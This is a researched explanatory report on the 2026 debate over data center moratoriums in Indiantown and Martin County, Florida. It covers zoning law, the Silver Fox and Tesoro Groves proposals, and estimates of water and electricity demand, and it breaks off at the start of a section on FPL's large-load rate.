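# The debate over data center moratoriums in Indiantown and Martin County, Florida

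## Indiantown, Martin County and how Florida towns control building

In 2026 the village of Indiantown, Florida, and surrounding Martin County debated whether to adopt a *moratorium* on data centers, a temporary ban on accepting or approving a kind of development application. On September 1, Indiantown's council voted 4-1 against a pause for the time being. Most members wanted legal language that could survive a lawsuit, according to Garcia (2026) in *Indiantown council votes against pausing data center projects*. On October 27, the county's commissioners voted 4-0 for a one-year moratorium, Sutton (2026) reported in *Martin County approves 1-year pause on new data center development*.

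The council returned to the subject in early November, when it advanced a moratorium ordinance and scheduled a further vote for November 19 (Breckenridge, 2026, *Indiantown moves forward moratorium, new committee for data centers*). The county's moratorium took effect in October, but it does not cover every project. One developer had filed an application that met the county's requirements before the commissioners' final vote, and that application remained under consideration (Breckenridge, 2026, *Data center still under consideration as Martin County moratorium takes effect*).

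Two plans started the argument inside the village. The company Silver Fox 606 proposed Silver Fox, a data center of roughly 2 million square feet. The other plan covers Tesoro Groves, a 5,722-acre property tied to Florida Power and Light (FPL), the regional electric utility. A data center is one of the possible uses there.

### An inland farm village

Indiantown lies 22 miles southwest of Stuart, the county seat near the Atlantic coast, and about 12 miles east of Lake Okeechobee. Inside Climate News' *In Florida, an Agricultural Town in Need of an Economic Boost* gives its population as about 6,800. Martin County had 158,431 residents at the 2020 census, so about 4 percent of them live in the village. Farms and ranches in the region raise cattle, sugarcane, rice, sod and vegetables. They also grew a great deal of citrus until a disease called citrus greening left many groves fallow.

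Many residents are low-income people of color who work on that land. At the 2020 census, almost 70 percent of the village was Hispanic or Latino. It has a large community of Maya from Guatemala, who began arriving in the 1980s during that country's civil war. Some grew up speaking a Mayan language rather than Spanish. Language became a grievance in the data center dispute. Linda Byczko, who lives on the outskirts, told Inside Climate News that the council does nothing in Spanish, so many residents have no way of knowing what it is doing. The main street runs for only a few blocks. The nearest major supermarket is 23 miles away and the nearest hospital about 25. Some residents hope new industry would bring jobs and, in time, such services.

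The village's finances depend heavily on FPL and the state. FPL is the largest taxpayer and has also given money to local groups such as the YMCA. The state's support mainly concerns water. Indiantown had no water system of its own until September 2020, when it bought the water and sewer works from a private firm, Indiantown Company Inc., according to the Village of Indiantown. In the summer of 2026, Mayor Carmine Dipaolo told the council that the legislature had given the village more than $120 million and that the village was asking for more. "We're living on those grants," he said, according to WQCS's *Indiantown weighs next steps as data center proposals loom*. The $120 million amounts to more than $17,000 per resident. Dipaolo cited the funding as a reason not to try a pause of doubtful legality, which might damage relations with the lawmakers who provide the money.

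### Who governs which land

Florida divides planning power by territory. Under the planning chapter of the Florida Senate's *2024 Florida Statutes* (2024), a municipality plans for all the land inside its limits, and a county plans for *unincorporated* land, which is land outside any town or city. The statute allows exceptions. A municipality and a county can sign an agreement to share authority over particular areas, and a county with its own charter has whatever power over its towns the charter grants. Where no exception applies, a county or village can impose a moratorium only on the land it plans for.

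Consistent with this division, the Florida House of Representatives' *An act relating to Martin County* (2017) made Indiantown a municipality from December 31, 2017, gave all its powers to a five-member council, and required the village to adopt its own comprehensive plan and zoning. The council also acted as though the county's ban would not cover village land. Breckenridge (2026), in *Indiantown sets November 5 meeting for data center moratorium*, reported on October 26, the day before the county's vote, that the council had scheduled hearings on its own ordinance.

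Indiantown began with about 9,400 acres and later annexed the Tesoro Groves land, an area equal to about three-fifths of the original village. The annexation moved the decision about what FPL may build there from the county commission to the village council. The boundary can be confusing. At the county's October hearing, residents spoke against a data center proposed along western Kanner Highway, according to WJNO's *Another Florida County Votes To Approve Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Tesoro Groves, inside the village, also lies on both sides of Kanner Highway. The village utility has customers both inside and outside the village, according to the Village of Indiantown's *About Us*, so a building on county land may still depend on village water.

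Under the village charter, voters elect all five council members at large for four-year terms. Any action needs at least three votes in favor, however many members attend. The charter also lets the council call a special meeting on 24 hours' notice and lets a majority dismiss the village manager or attorney.

### What a hyperscale data center is

A data center is a building full of computer servers that store and process data for uses such as video streaming, cloud storage and AI. *Hyperscale* data centers are very large buildings or campuses that draw tens to hundreds of megawatts of electricity, or more. They run day and night and keep banks of generators in case the grid fails. According to Inside Climate News, a single site can use as much electricity as 500,000 homes, about as many as in metropolitan Orlando. Local rules can also cover much smaller sites. The moratorium in Lakeland,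 a city in central Florida, has a threshold of 50 megawatts, according to LkldNow's *Lakeland approves one year moratorium on data centers* (2026).

AI has increased the number of data center proposals because companies train and run large models on many thousands of power-hungry chips, and they need sites with enough land and electricity for them. According to a Pew Research Center analysis cited by Inside Climate News, the number of data centers would grow by 50 percent, to about 4,500, if developers finish the sites now in development. Many planned data centers are never built, however. About 67 percent of the planned sites are in rural areas, and 39 percent are in counties that have no data center yet.

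Indiantown has several things that data center developers look for. FPL owns solar arrays, substations and transmission lines in the area, and a large power plant stands northwest of town. Dead citrus groves offer large, open tracts. Christina Reichert, a lawyer at the environmental group Earthjustice, also pointed to FPL's latest rate settlement, which includes a lower rate for data centers near existing infrastructure. FPL says that building there reduces the need for upgrades and that large customers must pay their own costs. Developers have also sought sites elsewhere in the region, including western Palm Beach County, Fort Pierce, Okeechobee and Fort Meade, where city commissioners approved a 4.4-million-square-foot project in April 2026.

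### The path of an application

A company that wants to build a data center on a parcel inside Indiantown would first check the *comprehensive plan*, the village's long-range policy for growth. The plan includes a future land use map that assigns each parcel a broad category, such as light industrial. Indiantown initially used the county's plan and adopted its own on December 12, 2019, according to the Village of Indiantown's *Comprehensive Plan*. The plan overrides any zoning rule that conflicts with it.

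Zoning comes next and is more detailed. The Village of Indiantown's *Zoning Districts* divides the village into 13 districts, plus a special category for negotiated developments. A table lists the uses an owner may have in each district. The zoning already allows a *permitted use*, so the owner does not have to request a rezoning. Other uses must meet conditions set in the code (*conditional uses*) or need a special exception.

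Ethan Loeb, a lawyer for Silver Fox 606, told the council on September 1 that the village's rules already make a data center a permitted use in the heavy industrial district, where his client owns land (WQCS, *Indiantown council delays data center moratorium, fires village manager*, 2026). If Loeb is right, the council cannot block the project simply by declining to rezone. It can check the plans against the existing rules or try to change them.

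A landowner whose zoning does not allow a proposed use has to ask for new zoning, and sometimes for a change to the comprehensive plan. Officials in Alachua County, in northern Florida, have told residents that nobody can build a large data center there unless the county amends both its plan and its code.

The village's planning staff then review the proposal and write a report. The staff report on the first Silver Fox plan included details as specific as the number of transformers. If the proposal requires a rule change, a planning board holds a public hearing and makes a recommendation, and the elected council decides. To adopt such an ordinance, the council votes twice, at a *first reading* and a *second reading*, and the ordinance becomes law only after the second.

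Tesoro Groves instead used a *planned unit development*, or PUD, a zoning agreement that the owner and the village negotiate for one large property. It sets the permitted uses and conditions for that property alone. The FPL land needed a village zoning category in any case, because it had kept the county's agricultural zoning after annexation, although the village's future land use map designated it light industrial. In WQCS's *Indiantown council approves Tesoro Groves PUD after debate over data center concerns* (2026), Deanna Freeman, the village's community development director, defended the PUD as a source of "additional safeguards" that ordinary zoning would lack.

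The size limit illustrates what she meant. In the ordinary light industrial district, floor area may be up to twice the area of the lot. On 5,722 acres, the zoning would allow nearly 500 million square feet on paper, though nobody would build that much. Brian Nolan, a certified planner, told the council that the PUD limits development to roughly 2 million square feet of light industrial space or its equivalent in traffic, which is less than half of one percent of that maximum.

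A PUD can also expand the uses allowed on a property, which is what residents objected to. It gives the owner a list of uses that the village has agreed to in advance, and the list for Tesoro Groves leaves room for a data center. FPL's lawyer stressed at the hearing that the council was not approving any particular building. Any data center would still have to pass further steps. But after the agreement, opponents have a much harder time winning the argument over whether the land may hold one at all.

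### Where a moratorium stops an application

A moratorium usually blocks this process at the start. Lakeland's, for example, stopped the city from accepting or reviewing applications while staff wrote permanent rules. The zoning does not change in the meantime, so a data center that was a permitted use before the moratorium remains a permitted use. If the government has not adopted new rules when the moratorium expires, the owner can apply under the old ones.

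Wade Vose, then Indiantown's village attorney, advised in late August that any moratorium ordinance is itself a *land development regulation*, a local rule on how people may use and build on land. The village must advertise such a rule publicly, and the planning board must hold a hearing on it before the council can vote, WQCS's *Indiantown sets special meeting to discuss data center moratorium* reported.

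Adopting a moratorium can take months. Palm Beach County, Martin's neighbor to the south, planned its own in the summer of 2026. Its *Large-Scale Data Center Moratorium* (2026) lists permission to advertise on July 14, two advisory hearings on August 6, a first reading on August 27 and a second reading on September 24. That schedule gives developers who read the public notices more than ten weeks to rush in an application. Martin County took about two months. Its commissioners voted 4-1 in late August only to put a possible moratorium on their next agenda, according to WPTV's *Martin County commissioners move toward pause on data center development*, and adopted one on October 27.

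Governments usually close the gap by declaring *zoning in progress*, which means they are drafting new rules and will hold applications until they adopt them. Palm Beach County's commissioners used it in July, voting 5-2 to freeze new data center applications on unincorporated land while staff drafted the moratorium, according to Commercial Observer's *Palm Beach County Pauses Data Center Applications*. In August, Indiantown council member Janet Hernandez asked for something similar to give the village time to review its water and utility capacity.

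SB 180, a 2025 state law, limits local governments' ability to tighten their development rules after hurricanes. Lawyers and speakers at Indiantown's meetings disagreed about whether it rules out a moratorium. SB 484, a 2026 state law, sets standards for large data centers but, as Alachua County reads it, still lets local governments decide where the centers can be built.

The hardest cases are applications filed before a moratorium takes effect. A first reading does not put a moratorium into effect. The city commission of North Port, on Florida's Gulf coast, voted 4-1 at first reading for an 18-month moratorium, but the measure still needed a second vote, set for September 22, according to Sarasota Magazine's *Data Debate*. The draft would have held back final approval of an 896,000-square-foot project already before the city but let staff continue reviewing it. The one dissenting commissioner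 voted no because he wanted the review to stop too.

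## The first two projects: Silver Fox and Tesoro Groves, 2025 to spring 2026

Silver Fox 606 bought Indiantown land that was already zoned for heavy industry and planned a data center there. FPL began with farmland outside the village and asked the council to annex and rezone it, without specifying what it would build. By the end of April 2026, Silver Fox 606 had withdrawn its plan and FPL had received the zoning it requested.

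### Silver Fox's land and buildings

Silver Fox 606 dates from April 2025. State business records list only one manager, Nelson Ferreira, who owns a construction business in Juno Beach, according to WPTV's *Who's behind the massive data center planned for Indiantown?* By May 2025 the project had come up at a village meeting, where a staff member said Indiantown had other data center inquiries.

The company bought its site, about 606 mostly vacant acres off Warfield Boulevard, in June 2025 for $17.5 million, or roughly $29,000 an acre. The seller was Tampa Farm Services, according to CRE-sources' *Avison Young Closes $17.5M Sale Of ±606-Acre Industrial Development Site*. Avison Young, the seller's broker, called it the largest industrial land sale in Martin County since 2023. One of its brokers attributed the price to the site's power supply, rail connection and frontage on State Road 710.

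County records also show a mortgage that secures up to $35 million, of which the lender paid out $12 million in June 2025. The full amount is twice the price of the land but less than $18 per square foot of the planned buildings. Most of the construction money would therefore have had to come from elsewhere, and nobody said publicly where. WPTV could not establish who would own or run the finished data center, and Ferreira did not return its calls.

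WPTV later obtained the application through a public records request and reported in *Proposed data center in Indiantown would impact wetlands and protected species* that the plan called for four data center buildings, an AI lab, an FPL substation and two lakes. The radio host Brian Mudd wrote in *Q&A* that the lakes would be man-made and used for cooling, and that the development would take up 296 of the 606 acres. Most accounts put the floor area at about 2 million square feet, while Inside Climate News put it at 2.2 million. Mudd wrote that the buildings could have five stories, but WPTV, working from the application, gave a maximum of 50 feet, or three stories.

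According to the village staff report, the site would have had two independent feeders, four customer-owned transformers and four dedicated transmission feeds. Data centers commonly use independent feeders so servers can keep running if one line fails.

About 300 people would have worked there permanently, 248 of them in the four data center buildings. That is about one worker for every 6,700 square feet. Mudd reported another 400 jobs during construction. The applicant based the permanent figure on staffing at a Google data center in The Dalles, Oregon. WPTV asked Google whether it was involved in the project and got no answer. The comparison is weak evidence that Google was involved, since any developer could use its staffing as a benchmark.

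If the company's lawyer read the village code correctly, the land's heavy industrial zoning meant the company didn't need to request rezoning. It still needed the village to approve a *master site plan*, the overall layout of the property. Village staff were reviewing that plan in early 2026. Mudd wrote that at least three public hearings would have followed if the plan had gone forward.

### Wetlands, an eagle nest and gopher tortoises

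Officials of the South Florida Water Management District, the regional agency responsible for water supply and wetlands, had looked at the property and, according to the application, found a bald eagle nest, wood storks, sandhill cranes and signs of gopher tortoises, which Florida lists as threatened. Inside Climate News reported that an environmental assessment also noted the nest and the tortoises.

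The officials said the site had about 230 acres of wetlands. WPTV published that figure, but it also reported that the data center "would get built on 200 acres of wetlands" and that wetlands made up 40 percent of the site. Forty percent of 606 acres is 242, so 230 is the better figure for the whole property. The 200 acres, which Mudd used as the total, may be a looser estimate of it or only the part that construction would have affected.

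The property has 230 acres of wetlands and about 376 acres of other land, more than the 296 acres the project needed. On acreage alone, the developer could have avoided the wetlands entirely, and Mudd supposed that much of the wetland might stay undeveloped. If construction had covered 200 acres of wetlands, they would have made up about two-thirds of the developed area. How much wetland the developer could have avoided depends on where it lies, since scattered wetlands are much harder to build around than a single large one.

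Matthew Schwartz of the South Florida Wildlands Association reviewed the records and called the site the "wrong place" for a data center. He pointed out that three wildlife management areas lie nearby, and he expected noise from backup diesel generators and constantly running machinery to disturb animals beyond the property line. He acknowledged that nobody knew exactly what the effects would be.

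### The withdrawal in April

Silver Fox 606 withdrew the plan on a Wednesday in a letter to the village manager, according to WPTV's *Indiantown proposed data center plans scrapped as village sets record straight*. The date was most likely April 22 or April 29, the two Wednesdays between a planning board hearing on April 16 and a council meeting on April 30. WQCS's *Indiantown board advances rezoning on newly annexed land*, which covered the April 16 hearing, still described the project as a proposal without a scheduled public hearing. WQCS's report on the April 30 meeting called the withdrawal recent.

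Neither station reported a reason for the withdrawal, but both mentioned local opposition, which had grown quickly. Early on, WPTV had found residents who disliked the idea but wouldn't speak on camera, and others who talked about the data center as inevitable. About two months later, people were packing the council chamber. Opposition is a plausible explanation for the withdrawal, but no statement from the company confirms it.

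The company's later conduct suggests that it wanted to redesign the project. By September it had returned with a changed plan, as Solache (2026) reported in *Indiantown 'Project Silver Fox' data center plan returns with changes*. The new plan was for a "waterless" data center on less of the property, according to WIOD's *Indiantown Project Silver Fox Data Center Proposal Re-Submitted With Changes* (2026). The April letter had withdrawn only the master site plan application. Silver Fox 606 kept the land, which remained zoned for heavy industry.

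### Is the Silver Fox property a contaminated site?

At the council's special meeting on September 1, Rory Greenberg promised to clean up his property until the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could take it off the National Priorities List. The list covers the country's most seriously contaminated sites, which the EPA handles under its Superfund program. WQCS identified Greenberg as the owner of "the land where a data center is proposed." Because the same report discussed Silver Fox at length, a reader could easily conclude that Silver Fox's land is contaminated.

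Greenberg was almost certainly talking about another property. The listed site that fits his description is a former steel mill at 18300 Warfield Boulevard, about two miles northwest of Indiantown. It covers 151.6 acres, according to the EPA's *Fifth Five-Year Review Report for Florida Steel Corp. Superfund Site* (2021). The Silver Fox property, at 13820 Silver Fox Road, is four times as large.

The ownership records also differ. Silver Fox 606 bought its land from Tampa Farm Services. Floridian Natural Gas Storage owned the mill site in 2020 and had put it up for sale, according to the EPA's *Ready for Reuse* (2020). A year later, a sales flyer, BDBMC's *Floridian Industrial Parcel* (2021), advertised 145 acres of it for $12 million. If Greenberg owns the site, he must have acquired it since then or hold it through a company. A deed in his name would settle the question.

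The two properties could easily be confused because both have frontage on State Road 710, rail access and heavy industrial zoning, and both attracted interest from people who wanted to build data centers. If Greenberg's land is the mill site, it is a third possible data center location in the area, separate from Silver Fox and Tesoro Groves.

Florida Steel Corporation ran the mill from 1970 to 1982 and contaminated the soil and groundwater with metals, radioactive substances and polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), a group of toxic industrial chemicals. The EPA put the site on its list in September 1983. The company shipped about 8,000 tons of contaminated dust to a recycler, and dug up and incinerated about 11,200 tons of soil, sediment and dust containing PCBs. Its successor, Gerdau Ameristeel, finished the cleanup in 1999 and left a six-acre landfill on the property, which it intends to own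 permanently.

Contaminated groundwater seems to be the main remaining problem. Wells pumped it out until April 2009, when treatment stopped because a wildfire had destroyed much of the equipment. Eleven years later the EPA was still considering alternatives. In its 2021 review, the EPA found that hazardous substances remained above the levels that would allow unrestricted use. The rules for the site prohibit homes, schools, playgrounds and farming, and they restrict the use of groundwater. Industrial buildings are still possible, which helps explain why an owner might want a data center there. The EPA scheduled its next review for 2026.

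### FPL brings Tesoro Groves into the village

Tesoro Groves lies just south of Indiantown's former boundary. When FPL asked the village to annex it, the property held sugarcane fields, wetlands, solar panels and a transmission line. The council approved the annexation on January 22, 2026, according to WQCS's *Indiantown expands its borders, paves way for FPL* (2026).

State law then required the village to choose a category for the land on its future land use map. The county had assigned the property a mix of agricultural, institutional, conservation and utility categories. Village staff proposed light industrial for all of it. They sent the proposal to six state and regional agencies, including the water management district and the transportation department, and none objected within the 30-day review period. The council approved the change unanimously in February.

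Supporters at that stage talked mostly about money and jobs. Kevin Powers, a local businessman, argued that the village owed it to working people to help when FPL, its "largest economic partner," wanted to expand. Donna Carman, who had served on the Indiantown Chamber of Commerce, wanted the additional taxes to pay for roads, parks and the water system. They supported an FPL expansion in general, since the utility had not announced a data center or any other specific building.

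Greg Braun, who heads the conservation group Guardians of Martin County, saw some merit in developing the region's old citrus groves. He told Inside Climate News that they now offer little habitat and compared them to "brownfield sites waiting to be developed." He wanted the village to choose sites where construction would do the least harm. His argument applies better to dead groves than to the wetlands at Tesoro Groves, where alligators live.

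### What FPL may build there

The planned unit development (PUD), the negotiated zoning for the property, went to the village's Planning and Zoning Board on April 16. Jaime Gentile, representing FPL, told the board that the PUD would allow the light industrial and utility uses already permitted in the village code. His examples were electrical infrastructure, technology, research facilities, data processing centers, substations, transmission lines, solar energy and battery storage.

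Deanna Freeman, the village's community development director, told the board that the plan contained no buildings, tenants or final site design. It also did not reserve capacity in the water system or other infrastructure, which a developer does later, with the final site plan. Each phase of construction would need a final site plan, and WQCS reported that future projects would also require more public hearings. To build a data center, FPL or another company would therefore have to design it, show that the infrastructure could serve it, and return to the council for approval.

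Kloee Ciuperger, chief executive of the Economic Council of Indiantown, supported the PUD because it would let the village use the land for whatever best supported its economy, without having to pick an industry in advance. Board member Scott Watson predicted that projects like this could make Indiantown "the richest city in the state of Florida" within ten years. His reported remarks included no figures to support the forecast.

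Susan Gibbs-Thomas, another board member, objected to this flexibility. She argued that the genie would be "out of the bottle" by the time a company arrived with a specific project. The council would review any later plan, as Freeman and Gentile said, but the village would already have permitted the use. The board recommended the PUD 3 to 2, with Gibbs-Thomas and Christa Miley voting against it.

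The limit that the planner Brian Nolan described to the council, 2 million square feet or the equivalent in traffic, is somewhat open to interpretation too. Data centers have few workers for their size, so they generate relatively little traffic. If the village measured a project by traffic alone, a data center might be able to exceed 2 million square feet and stay within the limit. Traffic is also a poor measure of how much water and electricity a data center uses.

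### The council's vote on April 30

Before the final vote, an online petition, *Protect South Florida's Water Supply*, asked the council to wait until July 1, when SB 484, the new state law on large data centers, would take effect. About 600 people signed. The petitioners feared that the law's protections would not apply to projects approved before that date, and they objected that nobody had completed an independent study of the water supply.

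Their fear about timing was probably exaggerated in one respect, because the council was voting on zoning and a data center would still need later approvals, including any state water permit. Their argument about local control was stronger. SB 484 preserves local authority over where data centers may go, and by approving the list of uses, the council would exercise much of that authority before the law took effect.

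The council voted unanimously for the PUD on April 30, after hours of public comment. Inside Climate News placed the vote in May, in an article reposted on May 28 by Green (2026), *Florida agricultural town in need of an economic boost*. April 30 is the better date because WQCS gave it in a report on the meeting, and the petition, written beforehand, gave the same date for the final vote.

Daisy Sullivan, a resident, had asked the council to write a ban on data centers into the agreement. A ban would have tested the claim that the vote had nothing to do with data centers, because FPL could still have built its substations, solar panels and research buildings. The council approved the agreement without a ban.

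Council member Karen Onsager proposed that any company other than a utility pay a large deposit toward the village's water plant if it wanted to build a data center on the property. As she described it, the condition would not apply to a data center that FPL built for itself. After the vote she told the audience that "the hysteria has got to stop."

Ted Astolfi, a resident who runs the Economic Council of Martin County, defended the agreement as a compromise. He argued that ordinary zoning would suit business well enough, but that a PUD lets the village add safeguards and still broaden its tax base, so homeowners carry less of the tax burden.

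Vernestine Williams-Palmer, who voted yes, told Inside Climate News that the project's backers had answered her concerns about the environment. She also wanted to prevent hundreds of houses on the property because she expected them to bring congestion and sprawl. Nolan had told the council that, in theory, the land could otherwise hold more than 114,000 homes.

Despite her vote, she remained wary of the promises about data centers. Inside Climate News describes her as representing Booker Park, the historically Black neighborhood closest to Tesoro Groves. She asked who would compensate its residents if a data center damaged their health, and whether anyone would buy them homes elsewhere and cover their medical costs.

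FPL maintains that the council did not approve a data center, telling Inside Climate News that "no project was greenlit through this process." The utility listed a data center among the potential projects for the site, along with electrical infrastructure and research and IT facilities. Village manager Taryn Kryzda told WPTV that a substation was the only thing FPL had so far indicated it would build. These statements are consistent with the PUD. But the vote removed one obstacle to a data center, so many residents considered FPL's statement irrelevant.

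Bob Raynes, the lawyer who represented FPL at the April 30 meeting, returned to the council in August on behalf of Silver Fox 606 to warn against a moratorium.

### Complaints about secrecy

Residents complained about secrecy in both projects, but the facts of the two cases differ. Information about Silver Fox was hard to find from the start. The developer used a code name, taken from the road beside the property, that kept the operator anonymous. The village had not posted the application on its website, so WPTV had to file a records request to see it. The station first reported on the project in February 2026, about nine months after the May 2025 village meeting.

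Tesoro Groves went through a more open process. The council and the planning board took up the annexation, land use change and rezoning at public meetings, and FPL acknowledged before the final vote that it could build a data center there. But the process took 14 weeks from annexation to zoning, and anyone following it had to understand several technical decisions. Officials could truthfully say that none of those decisions approved a data center.

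Council member Williams-Palmer told Inside Climate News that she had learned of the proposals only recently. She said residents were "all up in arms" because they did not know what was happening. Eric Miller, a retired technology entrepreneur who keeps cows and chickens on five acres, was spending ten hours a day reading documents and following the projects. He wanted the village to slow down and "put it all on the table."

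Few people in Indiantown had much time to study the proposals. Residents told Inside Climate News that nobody had distributed information about them in Spanish, and that very little was available in any language. Most local leaders did not discuss the projects publicly outside council meetings. Linda Byczko, who had complained that the council did nothing in Spanish, believed this was why developers had chosen Indiantown. "They prey on a town that they know can't defend themselves," she said. There is no direct evidence of such a motive, and the land, zoning and power lines would have attracted developers anyway.

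An early version of SB 484, a state bill, would have barred government agencies from signing nondisclosure agreements about data centers, but lawmakers removed the provision before Governor Ron DeSantis signed the bill in May.

The distrust lasted through the summer. On September 1, Jean Wright told the council that residents had heard for months that there were "no hyperscale or large load data centers coming" and that they should ignore what they saw on social media. She asked for appropriate studies and a chance to take part before the village made its decisions, WQCS reported.

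## What large data centers would demand of local water, power and land

The studies that Jean Wright requested in September would have to start with a data center's electrical load and its cooling method. Nearly all the electricity that servers use turns into heat, so the load determines how much heat the building must remove. The cooling method determines how much water and extra electricity are needed to remove it, and how much noise the fans make.

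### How the cooling works

Older data centers blow chilled air past their servers. Racks of AI chips produce too much heat for air alone to remove, so developers increasingly bring liquid to the chips. LM Engineering Inspections and Consulting's *Breakdown of Datacenters and Hyperscale AI Datacenters* (2026) describes the usual method, in which liquid runs through channels in a metal plate on each chip. The liquid absorbs heat and flows to a heat exchanger, which passes the heat to a second stream without mixing the two. The cooled liquid then returns to the chips. Some operators instead submerge whole servers in a fluid that does not conduct electricity and circulate that fluid through a heat exchanger.

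Both methods are *closed-loop cooling* because the same liquid recirculates. The loop carries heat away from the chips, but the operator still has to release that heat outdoors, usually by evaporating water or blowing air.

In evaporative cooling, warm water from the heat exchanger trickles through a tower while fans pull air past it. Part of the water evaporates, which cools the rest before it goes back inside. The operator has to replace what evaporates. Minerals also build up in the remaining water, so the operator regularly drains some of it as wastewater and adds fresh water.

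Dry cooling works like a car radiator. Liquid runs through finned coils, and fans blow outdoor air over them. No water evaporates, but the air can't cool the liquid below the outdoor temperature. On a hot Florida afternoon the operator may therefore have to run chillers, which are large refrigeration machines. A chiller that removes four units of heat for each unit of electricity would need 25 megawatts to cool servers drawing 100 megawatts. Some chips can run on fairly warm liquid and need chillers for fewer hours, so the average extra electricity use can be much smaller.

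Evaporating a kilogram of water absorbs about 2.43 megajoules of heat. A one-megawatt load gives off 86,400 megajoules in a day, enough to evaporate roughly 35,600 kilograms of water, or 9,400 gallons. A 50-megawatt data center would therefore lose about 470,000 gallons on a day when evaporation did all the cooling, plus whatever water the operator drained off.

A village learns little from the term "closed-loop" until the developer explains how heat leaves the building. The Western Palm Beach Community Alliance, a residents' group, made this point in *The County's Consideration of the Proposed Project Tango AI Data Center* (2026), about a hyperscale data center proposed near the Everglades in Palm Beach County. The group quoted a study that found another company's closed-loop data center still needs up to 8 million gallons of water a day for evaporative cooling in the hottest weather.

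### What Indiantown's water plant could supply

Opponents often cite a maximum water use of 5 million gallons a day. Inside Climate News compared that amount to the water use of a town of up to 50,000 people, and local figures support the comparison. Indiantown's utility supplies 94 gallons per resident per day, according to the South Florida Water Management District's *Water Demand Projections* (2026), so 5 million gallons would serve about 53,000 people there. By the evaporation arithmetic, a data center would use that much at a load of about 530 megawatts. The maximum is plausible for a very large campus on a hot day, but it is about ten times too high for a 50-megawatt building.

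The estimate for Deep Park, the 896,000-square-foot project in North Port, is far lower. Doleatto (2026), in *New North Port Data Center Filings Detail Water Use, Wetland Impacts*, reported that the applicant expects to use 15,500 gallons of drinking water on an average day and 23,250 on the busiest. The application did not clearly identify the cooling system or state whether the estimate included cooling water. It probably includes very little, because evaporating all 15,500 gallons would remove the heat from a load of only about 1.6 megawatts. Deep Park would either use dry cooling or need cooling water beyond the estimate.

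Indiantown's plant can treat 1.29 million gallons a day, but its state permit, which expires in 2029, limits it to pumping 1.17 million gallons of raw water, according to the South Florida Water Management District's *Public Supply Utility Summaries* (2021). The district estimates that the village needed 620,000 gallons of raw water a day in 2024 to supply 600,000 gallons of treated water. The utility's undated notice, *Water Source*, gives a lower figure of 400,000 to 500,000 gallons. By the district's figures, the village could have pumped about 550,000 more gallons a day under its permit.

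A project with Deep Park's estimated demand would use about 3 percent of that margin, while a 50-megawatt center that relied on evaporative cooling would use most of it. Five million gallons would be more than eight times what the village now supplies and nearly four times what its plant can treat.

The margin may disappear even without a data center. The district expects the number of people the utility serves to grow from 6,410 in 2024 to 11,650 in 2030. With average rainfall, the village would then need 1.19 million gallons of raw water a day, slightly more than its permit allows. In a one-in-ten-year drought, demand for treated water would reach 1.29 million gallons a day, the plant's entire capacity.

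In the Florida Senate's *Local Funding Initiative Request* (2025), the village asked the state for $22.5 million toward a larger, $33.4 million plant that would treat 2 million gallons a day by reverse osmosis, which forces water through a fine membrane. The village planned to finish the plant in November 2027 and described its existing distribution system as "obsolete and failing." Reverse osmosis typically loses a quarter of the water it takes in. If the 2 million gallons is treated water, the village would have to pump about 2.7 million gallons a day to produce it, more than twice what its permit allows. The new plant's output would still be less than half of the 5-million-gallon ceiling.

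In early July 2026, Indiantown's water system lost pressure throughout the village. In its *Boil Water Advisory* (2026), the village told all customers to boil their drinking water. The order was still in force on July 9, while the village waited for a second set of clean samples. Spare capacity at the plant would not have prevented this failure in the pipes, and adding a large customer to a fragile network could make another failure harder to manage.

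The county's system is much larger but could not easily supply 5 million gallons either. Martin County Utilities supplied about 11.6 million gallons a day in 2024, and its plants had a permitted capacity of 13.5 million when the district last summarized them in 2021.

A data center could also use treated wastewater. Indiantown could treat up to 750,000 gallons a day in 2021, enough to remove the heat from about 80 megawatts by evaporation, but the village probably doesn't produce that much wastewater, since it uses only 600,000 gallons of drinking water a day. The developer could instead ask the water management district for a permit to pump its own water. SB 484 now requires extra review of these permits for large data centers.

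Five million gallons a day is about 3 percent of what farms in and around Martin County already use. The South Florida Water Management District (2021) estimated that agriculture in its Upper East Coast region, which includes the county, used about 175 million gallons a day in 2019. The district also expected the region to lose 12,369 acres of citrus by 2045, saving 14.5 million gallons a day, or about 1,170 gallons per acre. At that rate, 296 acres of citrus, the area Silver Fox first planned to develop, would need about 350,000 gallons a day, roughly the same as evaporative cooling for a 37-megawatt data center.

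The farm comparison makes the fear of draining the region look exaggerated, at least for a smaller data center. It is less reassuring about the village's supply, because farm irrigation doesn't pass through Indiantown's treatment plant, and water that a grove stops using isn't automatically available to a data center elsewhere.

### What a "waterless" design still uses

Silver Fox 606 later promised a "waterless" data center, which would have to avoid evaporative cooling. It would still need water to fill the cooling loop and top it up after leaks and maintenance, unless the loop held another fluid. It would also need water for drinking, toilets, cleaning and fighting fires.

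Project Tango's developer, PBA Holdings, estimated that the project would use about 5,000 gallons of drinking water a day, mostly for employees, according to Inside Climate News' *An AI Data Center at the Edge of the Everglades*. Indiantown could easily supply that. But PBA's plans also included a 20,000-square-foot water treatment building, PBA had considered evaporative cooling in an earlier version, and county staff wrote in December 2025 that the cooling method had "not been determined." A developer's promise of low water use is much more reliable when the approval forbids a later change in cooling method.

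### How many homes a data center equals

FPL bases its standard household bill on 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month, according to *PSC Approves FPL Rate Schedule Increase* (2025). A data center that draws a constant 50 megawatts would use 36.5 million kilowatt-hours in an average month of 730 hours, as much as 36,500 homes. At 2.5 people per home, those homes would house about 91,000 people, more than half the population of Martin County. A data center that draws a constant gigawatt would use as much as 730,000 homes.

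The claim that one data center uses as much power as 500,000 homes implies a constant load of about 685 megawatts. That figure is reasonable for the largest AI campuses but almost 14 times too high for a 50-megawatt data center. Opponents of Project Tango estimate that it would draw more than 600 megawatts, while LM Engineering Inspections and Consulting assumed 1,000 megawatts. The Alliance put Florida's largest existing data center at 35 megawatts.

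| Constant load | Equivalent homes | Water evaporated per day, if evaporation does all the cooling |
|---|---|---|
| 35 megawatts (largest existing Florida data center, per the Alliance) | 25,600 | 330,000 gallons |
| 50 megawatts | 36,500 | 470,000 gallons |
| 600 megawatts (opponents' minimum for Project Tango) | 438,000 | 5.6 million gallons |
| 1 gigawatt | 730,000 | 9.4 million gallons |

These figures assume that the data center always runs at full load. If it averaged 85 percent of its peak, a 50-megawatt center would use as much electricity as about 31,000 homes. Many Florida homes also use more than 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month in summer, which would lower the number of equivalent homes further, but neither correction changes the scale.

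### FPL's large-load rate

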